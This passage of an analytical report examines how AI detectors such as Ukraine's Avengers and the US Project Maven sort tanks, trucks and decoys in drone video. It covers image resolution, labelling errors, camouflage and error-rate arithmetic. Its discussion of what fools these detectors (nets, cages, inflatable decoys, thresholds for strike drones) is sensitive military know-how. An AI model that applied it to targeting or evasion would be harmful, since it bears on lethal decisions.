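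Removing the box is right for a harvester, but a new type of armoured vehicle with equally low scores would vanish too. A category for unknown objects would keep the box on the screen and leave the decision to the operator, who can enter an object in DELTA as unknown. Such a category helps only if the model gives the object low scores for the known categories. If a harvester's long pipe for unloading grain looks enough like a gun barrel, the raw score for "tank" may be high, and none of these methods will catch the mistake.

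The label a model gives even a familiar vehicle depends on the categories its developers chose. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), a paper on radar images, describes the T-72 as a tracked battle tank, the BMP-2 as a tracked infantry fighting vehicle and the ZIL-131 as a wheeled truck. Few lists for drone or satellite images are so detailed. Kostiv and colleagues sort the vehicles in their test videos into heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, and trucks. *DGE-YOLO* (2025), a detector for paired daylight and infrared drone images, has five civilian categories: car, truck, bus, freight car and van. The satellite detector in *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025) has "other vehicle" and "non-vehicle" as well as cars and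 trucks. The table shows the best category in each list for three vehicles.

| Category list | T-72 | BMP-2 | ZIL-131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostiv and colleagues | Heavily armoured | Heavily armoured | Truck |
| Liezenga and colleagues | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| *DGE-YOLO* | None | None | Truck |
| *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* | Other vehicle | Other vehicle | Truck |

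The BMP-2 does not clearly fit either of Kurier's two categories, tank and transport vehicle, because it has a turret and tracks like a tank but is built to carry soldiers. A model that used Kostiv and colleagues' categories would separate tanks from supply trucks but give a tank and a BMP-2 the same label. The published information does not show which categories Avengers uses. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine names neither trucks nor infantry fighting vehicles among the targets in its training data, but its weekly counts suggest that Avengers does detect trucks.

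### How many pixels a label needs

No list helps if the vehicle is too small in the picture. If each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground, a vehicle 3 metres wide is 12 pixels across, and a person seen from above, about half a metre across the shoulders, is two pixels across.

The usual rule of thumb for what people can make out at such sizes goes back to experiments that John Johnson, of a US Army laboratory in Virginia, presented in 1958. Trained observers looked at military targets through an image intensifier, a device for seeing in low light. Johnson moved each target to the distance at which observers could only just detect it, then placed a bar pattern beside it and made the bars finer until the observers could barely separate them. He measured the necessary sharpness by the number of line pairs (one dark and one light bar) that fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He repeated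 this for harder tasks, such as telling what kind of object it was.

*Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) reproduces the results. On average, observers needed 1.0 line pair to detect a target, 4.0 to recognise its class, such as truck or tank, and 6.4 to identify it. Recognition took 3.5 line pairs for an American M-48 tank and 4.5 for a truck. In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Walter Lawson, lowered the general value for recognition to 3.0 and added a level at 2.5 for telling tracked from wheeled vehicles, which they called classification. They used "recognition" for sorting a vehicle into "tank" or "truck", which counts as classification in the text above.

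All these values mark the point at which observers succeed half the time. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give a formula for other sizes:

P = (N/N₅₀)ᴱ / (1 + (N/N₅₀)ᴱ), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 × N/N₅₀

N is the number of line pairs across the target and N₅₀ the number needed for a 50% chance of success. A line pair takes at least two pixels, one dark and one light, so 12 pixels give at most 6 line pairs. With the 1974 values, the formula produces these chances for the 3-metre vehicle:

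| Ground per pixel | Pixels across | Tracked or wheeled | Tank or truck | Type of tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 30 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 25 cm | 12 | 98% | 94% | 45% |
| 50 cm | 6 | 66% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 m | 3 | 17% | 11% | 2% |

At 25 centimetres per pixel, a tank can be told from a truck fairly safely, but at 50 the distinction is a guess. A drone only has to double its distance from the vehicle, with the same camera and zoom, to go from 25 to 50. Even a picture at 10 centimetres per pixel may show only that a tank is a T-72. Donohue quotes a US Air Force definition that gives "an enemy tank" as an example of identification, but sharpness alone won't show whose tank it is, because both the Russian and Ukrainian armies use T-72s.

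The person in the example spans only one line pair. Johnson's observers needed 1.5 line pairs to detect a standing soldier and 3.8 to recognise one. Recognition would take about 7 centimetres of ground per pixel, which is enough to tell a person from other objects but not necessarily to tell what the person is doing there.

The background can matter as much as the target's size. Donohue cites experiments from the early 1980s in which David Schmieder and Marshall Weathersby varied the clutter, or how much the surroundings resembled the target in brightness and scale. A target with one line pair had a 95% chance of detection against a plain background, 50% with moderate clutter and 2% with heavy clutter. Detecting a vehicle in a ruined village therefore takes a much more detailed picture than detecting the same vehicle in an open field.

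The Johnson criteria are too rough to predict how Avengers performs. They come from laboratory tests with people. Sjaardema and colleagues note that engineers often remember the simple rule of four pixels for detection but forget the conditions behind it. The US Army has replaced the criteria with a newer measure for modern cameras, according to *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*. A neural network might also use faint differences in brightness a person would overlook, but it cannot recover detail the camera never recorded. Kostiv and colleagues report that video compression and streaming degrade the picture further before their software receives it.

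Tests of current detectors confirm that small objects are the main difficulty. Liezenga and colleagues used new footage of people and vehicles, including T-72s and other Soviet-designed equipment, that none of the models could have seen in training. They counted an object as small if it covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. At 25 centimetres per pixel, a vehicle 3 metres wide and 7 metres long measures 12 by 28 pixels, so it counts as small. If the software shrinks a full-HD frame to a width of 640 pixels, the vehicle measures only about 4 by 9.

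For small objects filmed from the air, no detector reached 10% on the study's strictest measure, average precision, which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its boxes are correct. The scores are low partly because the measure requires closely fitting boxes. It averages results over required overlaps (IoU) from 0.5 to 0.95. A box that is off by two pixels in each direction has an IoU of only 0.63 on the 12-by-28-pixel vehicle, but 0.95 on a vehicle that appears ten times as large. The models also tended to leave out the gun barrel, which the people who marked the images had included. A T-72 is about 7 metres long without its barrel and 9.5 with it, so a perfect box around the hull would have an IoU of about 0.74 and fail the stricter requirements, although the difference would hardly matter to an operator.

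Even with a required overlap of only 0.5, the best score for aerial images of all sizes was 27%, from a model that had received extra training on civilian drone pictures. Without such training, the best score was 19%. The models only had to distinguish vehicles from people, because tanks, trucks and cars counted as one category. These scores don't show how well Avengers works, because its models train on footage from the front, while none of the tested models had trained on the military footage. But the scores do suggest why Avengers' developers, according to CSIS, concentrate their specialised models on small objects in low-resolution video.

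## Training data, decoys and vehicles the model has not seen

Avengers' developers trained it on video from the front, which gives it a clear advantage over the detectors in that test. How much this helps depends on whether people labelled the footage correctly and how much the front has changed since drones filmed it.

### From footage to a trained model

Ukraine's Defence Ministry has published the size of its training set but not the procedure for building it. Most developers of detectors follow a similar sequence of steps, illustrated here with a drone that films a BMP-2 on a snowy road for one minute.

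First, someone selects frames. A minute of video contains 1,500 of them, nearly all alike, so ten might be enough. The ministry evidently selects strictly too. In March 2026 it had "millions" of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. In August it put the total at 5 million, or very roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight. Played as video, all 5 million would last 56 hours. The selection should also include frames without military equipment, because a model trained only on fields with tanks in them does not learn to reject haystacks and barns.

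An annotator then draws a rectangle around the BMP-2 and picks a category from the list. Syzonenko, Klymenko and Hnatushenko compared several programs for this work in *Utilization of cloud infrastructure for dataset markup* and suggested Label Studio, running on rented Amazon servers. At one minute per frame, labeling 5 million frames would keep about 46 people busy for a year. Software can shorten this by carrying the rectangle from one frame to the next, so the annotator only has to correct it.

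A second person should check at least a sample of the labels. "Walrus", who develops AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that the quality of the labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, puts more weight on quantity. He said that an AI given 2 million hours of video would become "something supernatural", according to the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune. Walrus has the better case for sorting tanks from trucks, because an ordinary detector can't learn a category from unlabelled video. Unlabelled video is still useful for tracking. Kostiv and colleagues trained their tracking software by self-supervision, which means that it learned from the footage without labels.

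The developers next divide the frames into a training set, used to adjust the model's weights, and a test set, which they hold back. All ten frames of the BMP-2 should go in the same set. If nine are used for training and one for testing, the model can classify the test frame correctly by recognizing the snowy road, so the score is poor evidence that it will recognize the next BMP-2. A stricter test uses only flights recorded after the training footage, because the released model will have to work on later flights. The ministry has not explained how it divided the frames behind its 70% detection figure.

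If the new model does better than the old one, the developers release it. Operators then correct some of its labels, and the corrected pictures can become new training examples. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says it continuously adds data with practical value in combat, but it does not say whether this includes operators' corrections. Corrections would cover false alerts better than missed vehicles. An operator can reject a false alert on a haystack, but a vehicle that set off no alert gets into the training data only if somebody finds it another way.

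### Who labels the frames, and what a wrong label does

The ministry has not said who labels its frames. Most of them come from DELTA, where soldiers' map entries can already hold a picture and a label, so these entries are a likely starting point. But a soldier trying to report a target quickly has no reason to draw a precise box around it. Some units have their own staff for footage. The VIDARR Unmanned Systems Battalion's job advertisement for an *Information Processing Duty Officer* lists processing drone photos and videos and recording strikes among the duties, but doesn't mention preparing data for AI.

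Commercial firms do some labelling for the Ukrainian military. Label Your Data, a company that prepares training data, describes a project in which its annotators worked closely with soldiers in eastern Ukraine to mark target locations in drone video for software that corrects artillery fire. This division of labour is sensible because a trained annotator draws tight, consistent boxes, while a soldier from that stretch of front may recognise a shape under the trees as a howitzer.

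The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. Say that annotators have labelled a large set of BMP-2 pictures, and that 10% of the labels, scattered at random, read "tank". Training reduces a penalty, which for one picture is usually −ln(p), where p is the share the model gives to the annotator's label. If the model gives every BMP-2 picture the share q for "BMP-2" and the rest for "tank", the average penalty is:

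L(q) = −0.9 × ln(q) − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.9, where it equals 0.33. At 99% confidence, it rises to 0.47. Training therefore pulls the confidence score down to about 0.9, but the label is still right.

Wrong labels do much more harm if they are all on winter pictures, perhaps because one annotator labelled the winter flights and marked every vehicle with a turret as a tank. The model can then lower its penalty by learning that a tracked vehicle with a turret on snow is a "tank", and it will label next winter's BMP-2s as tanks with high confidence. If the same annotator also labelled the test frames, the test will count these mistakes as correct.

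Missing bounding boxes do similar damage, because when annotators overlook a vehicle under a net, training treats that part of the frame as background and penalises the model for detecting the vehicle.

### The archives, Avengers Labs and the Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine has far more raw footage than labelled footage, and several organisations hold it. The table gives the latest published size for each collection.

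| Collection | Run by | Reported contents | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCHI | A Ukrainian non-profit | 2 million hours of video, growing by 5 to 6 terabytes a day | End of 2024 |
| Avengers Labs | The Defence Ministry's innovation centre | 5 million annotated frames | August 2026 |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Brave1, with the ministry and Palantir | Daylight and thermal data on aerial targets, size unpublished | 2026 |
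| Enabled Intelligence | An American data-labelling company | Data from 500,000 hours of drone video | June 2026 |

OCHI's figure often looks more recent than it is. In January 2026, heise online's *Ukraine wants to make drone videos available to allies for AI training* dated Dmitriev's statement to a few weeks earlier, but he had made it more than a year before.

Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, offers a free training set of 26,442 annotated frames. Avengers Labs has about 190 times as many, but FLIR's frames contain nearly 20 boxes each, in categories such as cars, traffic lights and fire hydrants. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports "millions" of object detections for Avengers Labs. If these are the boxes in its 5 million frames, a typical frame has one or two.

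A cabinet resolution of March 2026 set the terms for opening Avengers Labs. Among other conditions, companies must have no Russian owners or business in Russia. In August the ministry announced the first licences for Ukrainian firms. On 24 August the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* named Britain as the first foreign partner. A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, as Livingstone reported. Denmark had joined by late November.

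These companies never receive the footage. Yurii Myronenko, by then the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that the companies send their training and validation code to a secure platform, which trains the model. The ministry also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. These rules protect soldiers whose positions the video shows, but they make errors harder to fix. A company whose model keeps labelling haystacks as tanks can search the training frames for the cause only as far as the platform allows. The delay, whose length is unknown, also means that outside developers must wait to train models on images of new kinds of vehicle.

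The Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform with a different purpose. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported its announcement in January in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. It runs on Palantir's software, and its first datasets show aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. In June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. By 27 November, it had more than 130 companies with over 1,000 models, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* in the Ukrainian IT magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

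All these models are for intercepting aerial targets, so their number doesn't indicate how well software distinguishes tanks from trucks. Press reports confuse the two platforms. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage*, for example, places the millions of annotated frames in the Dataroom. The confusion may soon stop mattering, because the ministry plans to merge the platforms, Компьютерное Обозрение reports.

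The 500,000 hours of footage in that headline belong to Enabled Intelligence, which offers its collection to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and other NATO-allied countries. UNITED24 Media calls the collection "pre-labeled". At 25 frames a second it would contain 45 billion frames, far too many for people to label by hand, so either software drew most of the boxes or most frames have none. DefenseScoop's headline, *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), is more careful, since data *from* that many hours could be a small selection.

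### The gap between training and the front

Distribution shift occurs when the pictures a model receives in use differ from those in its training. It can make an unchanged model less accurate. For example, a model might label 95% of vehicles correctly on bare ground and 60% in snow. If 5% of the test pictures show snow, its test accuracy would be 93%. In a January when 70% of the pictures show snow, its accuracy would fall to 71%.

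The Avengers team ran into such a gap in 2022, when it had to replace roadside cameras with drones. A change of sensor can cause another, since tracking objects in thermal video at night differs from tracking them in daylight, and each needs its own training and evaluation, according to "Jack", also a developer for the National Guard, who spoke to Euromaidan Press. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), people still need to adapt and train the model on drones with this kind of software for new or complex environments.

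The ministry has not broken down its 5 million frames by season, camera or type of vehicle, so outsiders can work out which mistakes are likely but not how often Avengers makes them.

### Snow, fog and wrecks

A tank with snow on its hull is harder to find than a dark tank on a white field, because the snow hides the edges from which the model calculates its features. A model trained mostly on summer footage will tend to miss it. Retraining on winter footage should help, and the ministry evidently has some, since the picture that accompanied its March announcement shows four vehicles in a snow-covered field, each with a green targeting marker.

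All four vehicles are wrecks. If the software placed those markers, it found the vehicles correctly, but no operator needed the alerts. Burnt-out vehicles can lie at the front for months, and a model that relies on shape may report them on every flight. A thermal camera helps distinguish them from working vehicles, since a wreck has no warm engine. An earlier entry on the DELTA map marking the vehicle as destroyed also helps.

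Fog is a different problem, because it removes detail before the picture reaches the model. Training on foggy pictures may stop the model from mistaking a blurred hedge for a truck, but it can't restore a vehicle that the camera did not record. Enabled Intelligence and the Dataroom both advertise footage from varied weather, but the Dataroom's footage shows drones in the sky, so it is little help for recognizing vehicles on the ground in fog.

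### Nets and improvised cages

Both armies hang nets over vehicles to make them resemble their surroundings, so the model's likely error is to miss a vehicle. Schmieder and Weathersby's experiments with cluttered backgrounds suggest that blending in can make a target much harder to detect, at least for people.

According to UNITED24 Media, a model's training examples need to include the different ways vehicles are hidden. Annotators can label a vehicle under a net only if they know it is there. One way to find out is to watch the video until the vehicle drives off, then go back and label the earlier frames. Thermal images can reveal a vehicle that has recently arrived, and tracks in the mud can lead an analyst to one that has cooled down. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists the detection of concealed equipment and soldiers among the existing uses of AI at the front, but gives no success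 rate. A success rate would be hard to measure in combat because nobody has a full count of the vehicles that stayed hidden.

Models can also misclassify tanks fitted with cages, the metal frames and sheets that crews weld on as protection against drones. Some Russian cages are so large that the tanks look like moving sheds. A cage can cover the turret and most of the tracks, which distinguish a tank from a truck. A model without such tanks in its training data may label one a truck, or mistake it for a building and discard the box.

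Retraining is the documented remedy here, and Ukraine is well placed to do it. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage is that it constantly updates its data. Western developers work with satellite images, terrain footage and mock-up targets. But crews build these cages themselves and no two look quite alike, so ten frames each of a hundred caged tanks are more useful for training than a thousand frames of one. Until the model is retrained, an operator can spot the mistake when an object labelled "shed" moves across a field.

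### Inflatable and wooden decoys

A decoy is built to cause a false alert. The model is likely to label an inflatable tank as a tank with high confidence, and more training on real tanks won't prevent this, because a good copy has the features the model uses to identify tanks. A separate "decoy" category could help if the copies differ visibly from the originals. Adding one would require many pictures of known decoys, which might come from strike footage because it shows targets up close.

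Thermal images offer a second check, but they are better for confirming real tanks than for identifying decoys. In a hypothetical set of 100 objects that look like tanks, 20 are decoys. If 60% of the real tanks have a warm engine and 5% of the decoys look warm, perhaps from the sun, then 48 of the 49 warm objects are real tanks, but only 19 of the other 51 objects are decoys.

| Thermal image | Real tanks | Decoys | Share that are real |
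|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 48 | 1 | 98% |
| Cold | 32 | 19 | 63% |

With these invented numbers, an object with a warm engine is almost certainly a real tank. A cold object is still more likely to be a tank than a decoy, because many real tanks are parked. An analyst would need other evidence, such as fresh tracks or a change of position since the previous flight.

Software that combines such clues automatically is still in development, at least in Britain. In December 2025 a British defence research agency used the Defence and Security Accelerator's *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* to invite proposals for systems that compare several sensors to detect attempts to deceive them. The first phase produced algorithms and simulated demonstrations. The second runs until December 2027 and is meant to demonstrate the technology on representative networks of sensors.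 How Avengers handles decoys is not public.

### Civilian vans and motorcycles

Soldiers on both sides drive ordinary vans, and Russian troops have also attacked on motorcycles. Even a correct "van" label doesn't show the operator who is inside. Teledyne FLIR's categories include cars, trucks and motorcycles, and none of them depends on who is driving.

A model becomes dangerous if its annotators label images using information the picture doesn't show. For example, they may know from a later report that a van carried ammunition and mark it as a military target. The van looks like any other, so the model learns to flag vans in general. The published list of targets in Avengers Labs has no civilian category, although the list may not be complete. If annotators don't mark civilian vans, the only labelled vans in the training data are the military ones.

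Retraining can't help a model distinguish vehicles that look the same on camera. Operators then have to rely on movement and location. The brigade that DW visited did this when it noticed a civilian vehicle stopping beside some trees. The stop was a reason to keep watching because soldiers might have been unloading there, though it could also have been a resident whose engine had failed.

### The same tanks on both sides

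Both armies use the T-72 and the BMP-2, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so shape alone doesn't show which side a vehicle is on.

A model can still give a confident answer. Drones mostly watch Russian positions, so perhaps 98 of every 100 T-72s in the footage are Russian. If annotators label them "enemy tank" and "friendly tank", the penalty calculation works as it did for the BMP-2s, and training pulls the score for "enemy tank" towards 0.98. A Ukrainian T-72 returning from the front also gets 0.98, because the score reflects only the share of Russian tanks among the T-72s in the footage.

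Painted markings can identify a vehicle in a close-up, but at 25 centimetres of ground per pixel, a symbol half a metre high is only two pixels tall. Mud or a net may also cover it.

It is more reliable to have the model label the vehicle as a tank and to establish its side from other evidence. DELTA suits this because its map shows friendly forces as well as targets. A T-72 ten kilometres behind Russian lines is almost certainly Russian. Close to the front, where units of both armies may hold parts of the same village, a position error of 70 metres can put a tank on the wrong side of the line. If a Ukrainian crew has moved forward without reporting its new position, the map will not show its tank where the drone found it.

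## Error rates at 50,000 images a day

A model can miss a vehicle, raise an alert over empty ground, or find a vehicle and give it the wrong label, so no single percentage covers all its errors. The daily number of each type of error depends on the model and on how many of the images show a vehicle.

### Misses, false alarms and wrong labels

All the inputs to this example are invented. Of Kurier's 50,000 images, 2,000 show one enemy vehicle each (500 tanks and 1,500 transport vehicles) and the other 48,000 show none. The model detects 70% of the vehicles, which matches a figure that Ukraine's Defence Ministry gives for Avengers. It raises a *false alarm*, an alert when no vehicle is present, on 2% of the empty images. A *confusion matrix* shows the results, with the true content of the images in the rows and the model's output in the columns.

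| Image shows | Label "tank" | Label "transport vehicle" | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 320 | 30 | 150 | 500 |
| Transport vehicle | 60 | 990 | 450 | 1,500 |
| No vehicle | 200 | 760 | 47,040 | 48,000 |
| Total | 580 | 1,780 | 47,640 | 50,000 |

*Recall* is the share of real vehicles that the model finds. Here it finds 1,400 of 2,000, or 70%, and misses 600. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. Of the model's 2,360 alerts, 960 are false alarms, so its precision is 59%. Two in five alerts would send an operator to look at a haystack or a ruined barn. If a wrong label also counts as a mistake, precision falls to 56%, because the model mislabeled 90 of the vehicles it found.

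A false alarm rate of 2% sounds low, but empty images outnumber the others by 24 to 1. The general formula is:

precision = r × v / (r × v + f × (1 − v))

Here r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and v is the share of images that show a vehicle. A model with the same recall but a lower false alarm rate of 0.5% would raise 240 false alarms a day and have a precision of 85%.

The value of v matters just as much, and it changes with the place and the day. If 10,000 of the 50,000 images showed a vehicle, the original model would have a precision of 90%. If only 200 did, its precision would be 12%. An operator watching a busy supply road could reasonably come to trust the model, then move to a quiet stretch of forest and find that seven in eight alerts from the same software are wrong.

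The problem is hard to see from *accuracy*, the share of all images that the model classifies correctly. The model in the example is 97% accurate at detecting whether an image contains a vehicle, but a program that never raised an alert would be 96% accurate, because 96% of the images contain no vehicle.

### What the ministry's 70% covers

Avengers can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds, according to *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, a Ukrainian Ministry of Defence release about the 2025 London Defence Conference. The 70% is a recall figure. A model that marked every object as a target would have a recall close to 100%, so the figure means little without precision or a false alarm rate, and the ministry gave neither. It also left out the test conditions and the results for each category, so Avengers might, for example,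 find 90% of tanks but only 50% of trucks.

The task being measured is also uncertain. The ministry's release uses the word "identify", while Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, which the ministry also prepared, says that Avengers can "recognize and classify" 70% of the equipment. The choice of task would change the figure, since the model in the example detects 70% of tanks but labels only 64% of them as tanks.

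In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine repeated the 70% figure, this time for all enemy targets, by day and night. The ministry probably reused the old figure with looser wording, since more than a year of new training data would be unlikely to leave the result exactly the same. If "all targets" does include soldiers, who are much smaller in the images than vehicles, a recall of 70% would be an improvement on 2025. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media was still citing the 2025 figures.

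Calculating recall requires a count of the vehicles in the video, which usually comes from annotators who watch it and mark every vehicle they see. Suppose they mark 840 of 1,000 vehicles and the model finds 588 of those 840. Its measured recall is 70%, but if it also misses the 160 vehicles that the annotators overlooked, its true recall is 59%. If it finds some of the 160, the test counts them as false alarms.

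The published weekly count of detections isn't enough to calculate the model's error rates, because different rates can produce the same count. If all 12,000 detections a week in 2024 were correct and recall was 70%, about 17,100 pieces of equipment were visible and the model missed about 5,100. If precision was 59%, as in the example, and recall was still 70%, only about 7,100 of the detections were correct and the model missed about 3,000.

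The 2.2-second figure measures speed, not accuracy. Digital State UA writes "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make it a best case. The figure also depends on whether timing starts when the vehicle enters the picture or when the frame reaches the server. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 24 metres in 2.2 seconds, so the delay is harmless for most purposes.

### Moving the threshold

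The next table shows how the mix of mistakes in the example changes with the confidence threshold. Its figures are based on two bell curves of equal width, one for the scores of empty images and one for the scores of images with a vehicle. Real scores follow such curves only roughly.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Vehicles found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
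| Low | 90% | 10% | 1,800 | 200 | 4,800 | 27% |
| Medium | 70% | 2% | 1,400 | 600 | 960 | 59% |
| High | 50% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 81% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 400 more vehicles and adds 720 false alarms, fewer than two for each extra vehicle. Lowering it from medium to low finds another 400 but adds 3,840 false alarms, almost ten for each. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. If an operator only has to glance at a picture, checking ten false alarms may be acceptable to find one artillery piece. A strike drone that locks onto whatever its software detects needs the high threshold or a better model.

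The published 70% therefore applies to one threshold setting. The ministry could presumably have announced 80% by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. To compare two models fairly, a tester has to measure both at the same false alarm rate or across the full range of thresholds.

### Many frames of one tank

Video gives the model many chances to detect the same tank, which would make mistakes very rare if errors in each frame were independent. With a 70% chance of detection per frame, the model would miss a tank in ten straight frames about six times in a million. The software could also filter out false alarms by waiting for three alerts in a row. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per frame, three in a row on the same empty spot would occur eight times in a million.

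But errors in successive frames are not independent. A haystack that looks like a truck in one frame looks like one in the next, and a tank under a net can go undetected for the whole minute it is in view. If the 2,000 images with a vehicle in the example are ten stills each of 200 vehicles, the 600 misses could be all ten stills of 60 vehicles, or three stills of every vehicle. Recall per image is 70% in both cases, but the model misses 60 vehicles entirely in the first and none in the second.

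Repetition also makes a test look more reliable than it is. Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent observations a set of repeated ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In this formula, n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between results for frames of the same vehicle, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). A test on 1,000 frames, with 50 frames of each of 20 vehicles and ρ = 0.8, provides about as much information as 25 independent frames. The margin of error around a recall of 70% is then about 18 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,000 independent frames.

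A new kind of evidence, such as a thermal image or a view from another angle, is more useful to an operator than another alert from the same clip because it can show that the original label was wrong. Video from another drone helps less if the same model analyses it, since the model may repeat its mistake.

### Project Maven and human analysts

The best-known comparison between software and people in this work comes from the US Army. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, originally used AI to find objects in drone video. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024), citing a Bloomberg report, describes a 2020 exercise in which soldiers from the 18th Airborne Corps used the software to scan satellite images at an army base in North Carolina. The software proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, the soldiers confirmed the choice, and the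 system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

According to the news platform Nordot, Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Another summary, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, gives the same 84% and 60% figures for "objects" in general and adds that the training data emphasised deserts.

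These percentages are probably close to recall, but neither summary includes false alarms, the time soldiers had for each picture, or the soldiers' own score in snow. People also find snow-covered tanks harder to see, so some of the fall to 30% may be due to harder pictures. Maven's 60% and Avengers' 70% aren't directly comparable because they come from different sensors, targets and tests.

Maven's false alarms are better documented in accounts of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports from the book that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia in 2017 were wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes an accuracy of about 80% a week into combat trials, which it places in the Middle East. Both figures can be true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a person, and a model finds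 90 of these people but raises 190 false alarms. It classifies 800 images correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but about two thirds of its 280 alerts are wrong.

Early models labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees as people, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the same book. Models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against the green jungle than they had against Afghanistan's yellow ground.

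According to the review, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine long after it was deployed there. A full-HD frame at 25 centimetres of ground per pixel covers about 0.13 square kilometres, so at that rate it would contain 1.3 false detections on average. Fifty thousand such frames would contain about 65,000, nearly seventy times as many as in the invented example. Maven was searching other kinds of images, including satellite pictures, and the true rate for Avengers could be far lower, but the comparison shows that the 2% in the example is not pessimistic.

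Much has changed since the tests that produced the 60% figure. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. Over 2021 and 2022, the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

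*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how members of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. Such a correction depends on someone noticing the decline, and a rise in false alarms is easier to notice than a rise in misses.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that by 2026 Maven had become the main targeting platform of the US armed forces, and that by all accounts its performance had improved dramatically since 2024. The paper documents improvements in speed and staffing but gives no new figure for recall or precision. The 60% figure is therefore out of date, but there is no public number to replace it.

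### Detector tests since 2025

Public tests on drone images are newer, though none includes Avengers. The best detector in Liezenga and colleagues' test reached an average precision of 27% on aerial images. That figure can't be compared directly with a recall of 70%, because average precision is the mean of a model's precision at different levels of recall. The civilian traffic study's 90.8% for detection comes from an easier setting, since roads are a plain background and drivers don't hide from the camera.

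Other recent work is more useful for its test design. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) calculates average precision separately for each vehicle category. It also uses two image sets, one taken from a higher altitude over Cyprus, so a model can't do well just by suiting one camera height. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) add thermal and night-time versions to a set of military drone images because the original set didn't cover those conditions.

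The ministry's claim that the system works "both day and night" needs that kind of breakdown. If 70% of the test video came from daytime flights, a recall of 85% by day and 35% at night would average 70%, but an operator on a night shift would need to know the night figure.

### People with and without the software

The soldiers' 16% error rate covers only the pictures they examined. Human recall is zero for pictures that nobody looks at, so an AI with an error rate of 30% or 40% can still find things there that soldiers would miss.

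People miss things even when they are watching closely. Manson describes five people who stared at one screen all day and still missed a lot. *Point, click, destroy* describes an American drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team later ran the same video through the software, it detected him in less than a second. This single case doesn't show how often the software would have mistaken other things for people. Kraus recounts another case, in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a live raid whom none of the human screeners had seen. That is good evidence that software and people sometimes miss different things.

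CSIS's study of Ukraine adds that recognition software reduces the work of soldiers, whose performance varies with fatigue, stress and skill. The argument for AI sorting is strongest when there are too few people to watch all the video. The next table extends the invented example with assumed error rates for people. They find 84% of the vehicles in the images they examine and wrongly report a vehicle in 0.5% of the empty ones. When they check the model's alerts, they again recognise 84% of the real vehicles, but they accept 5% of the false alarms, because those are the empty images that look most like they contain vehicles.

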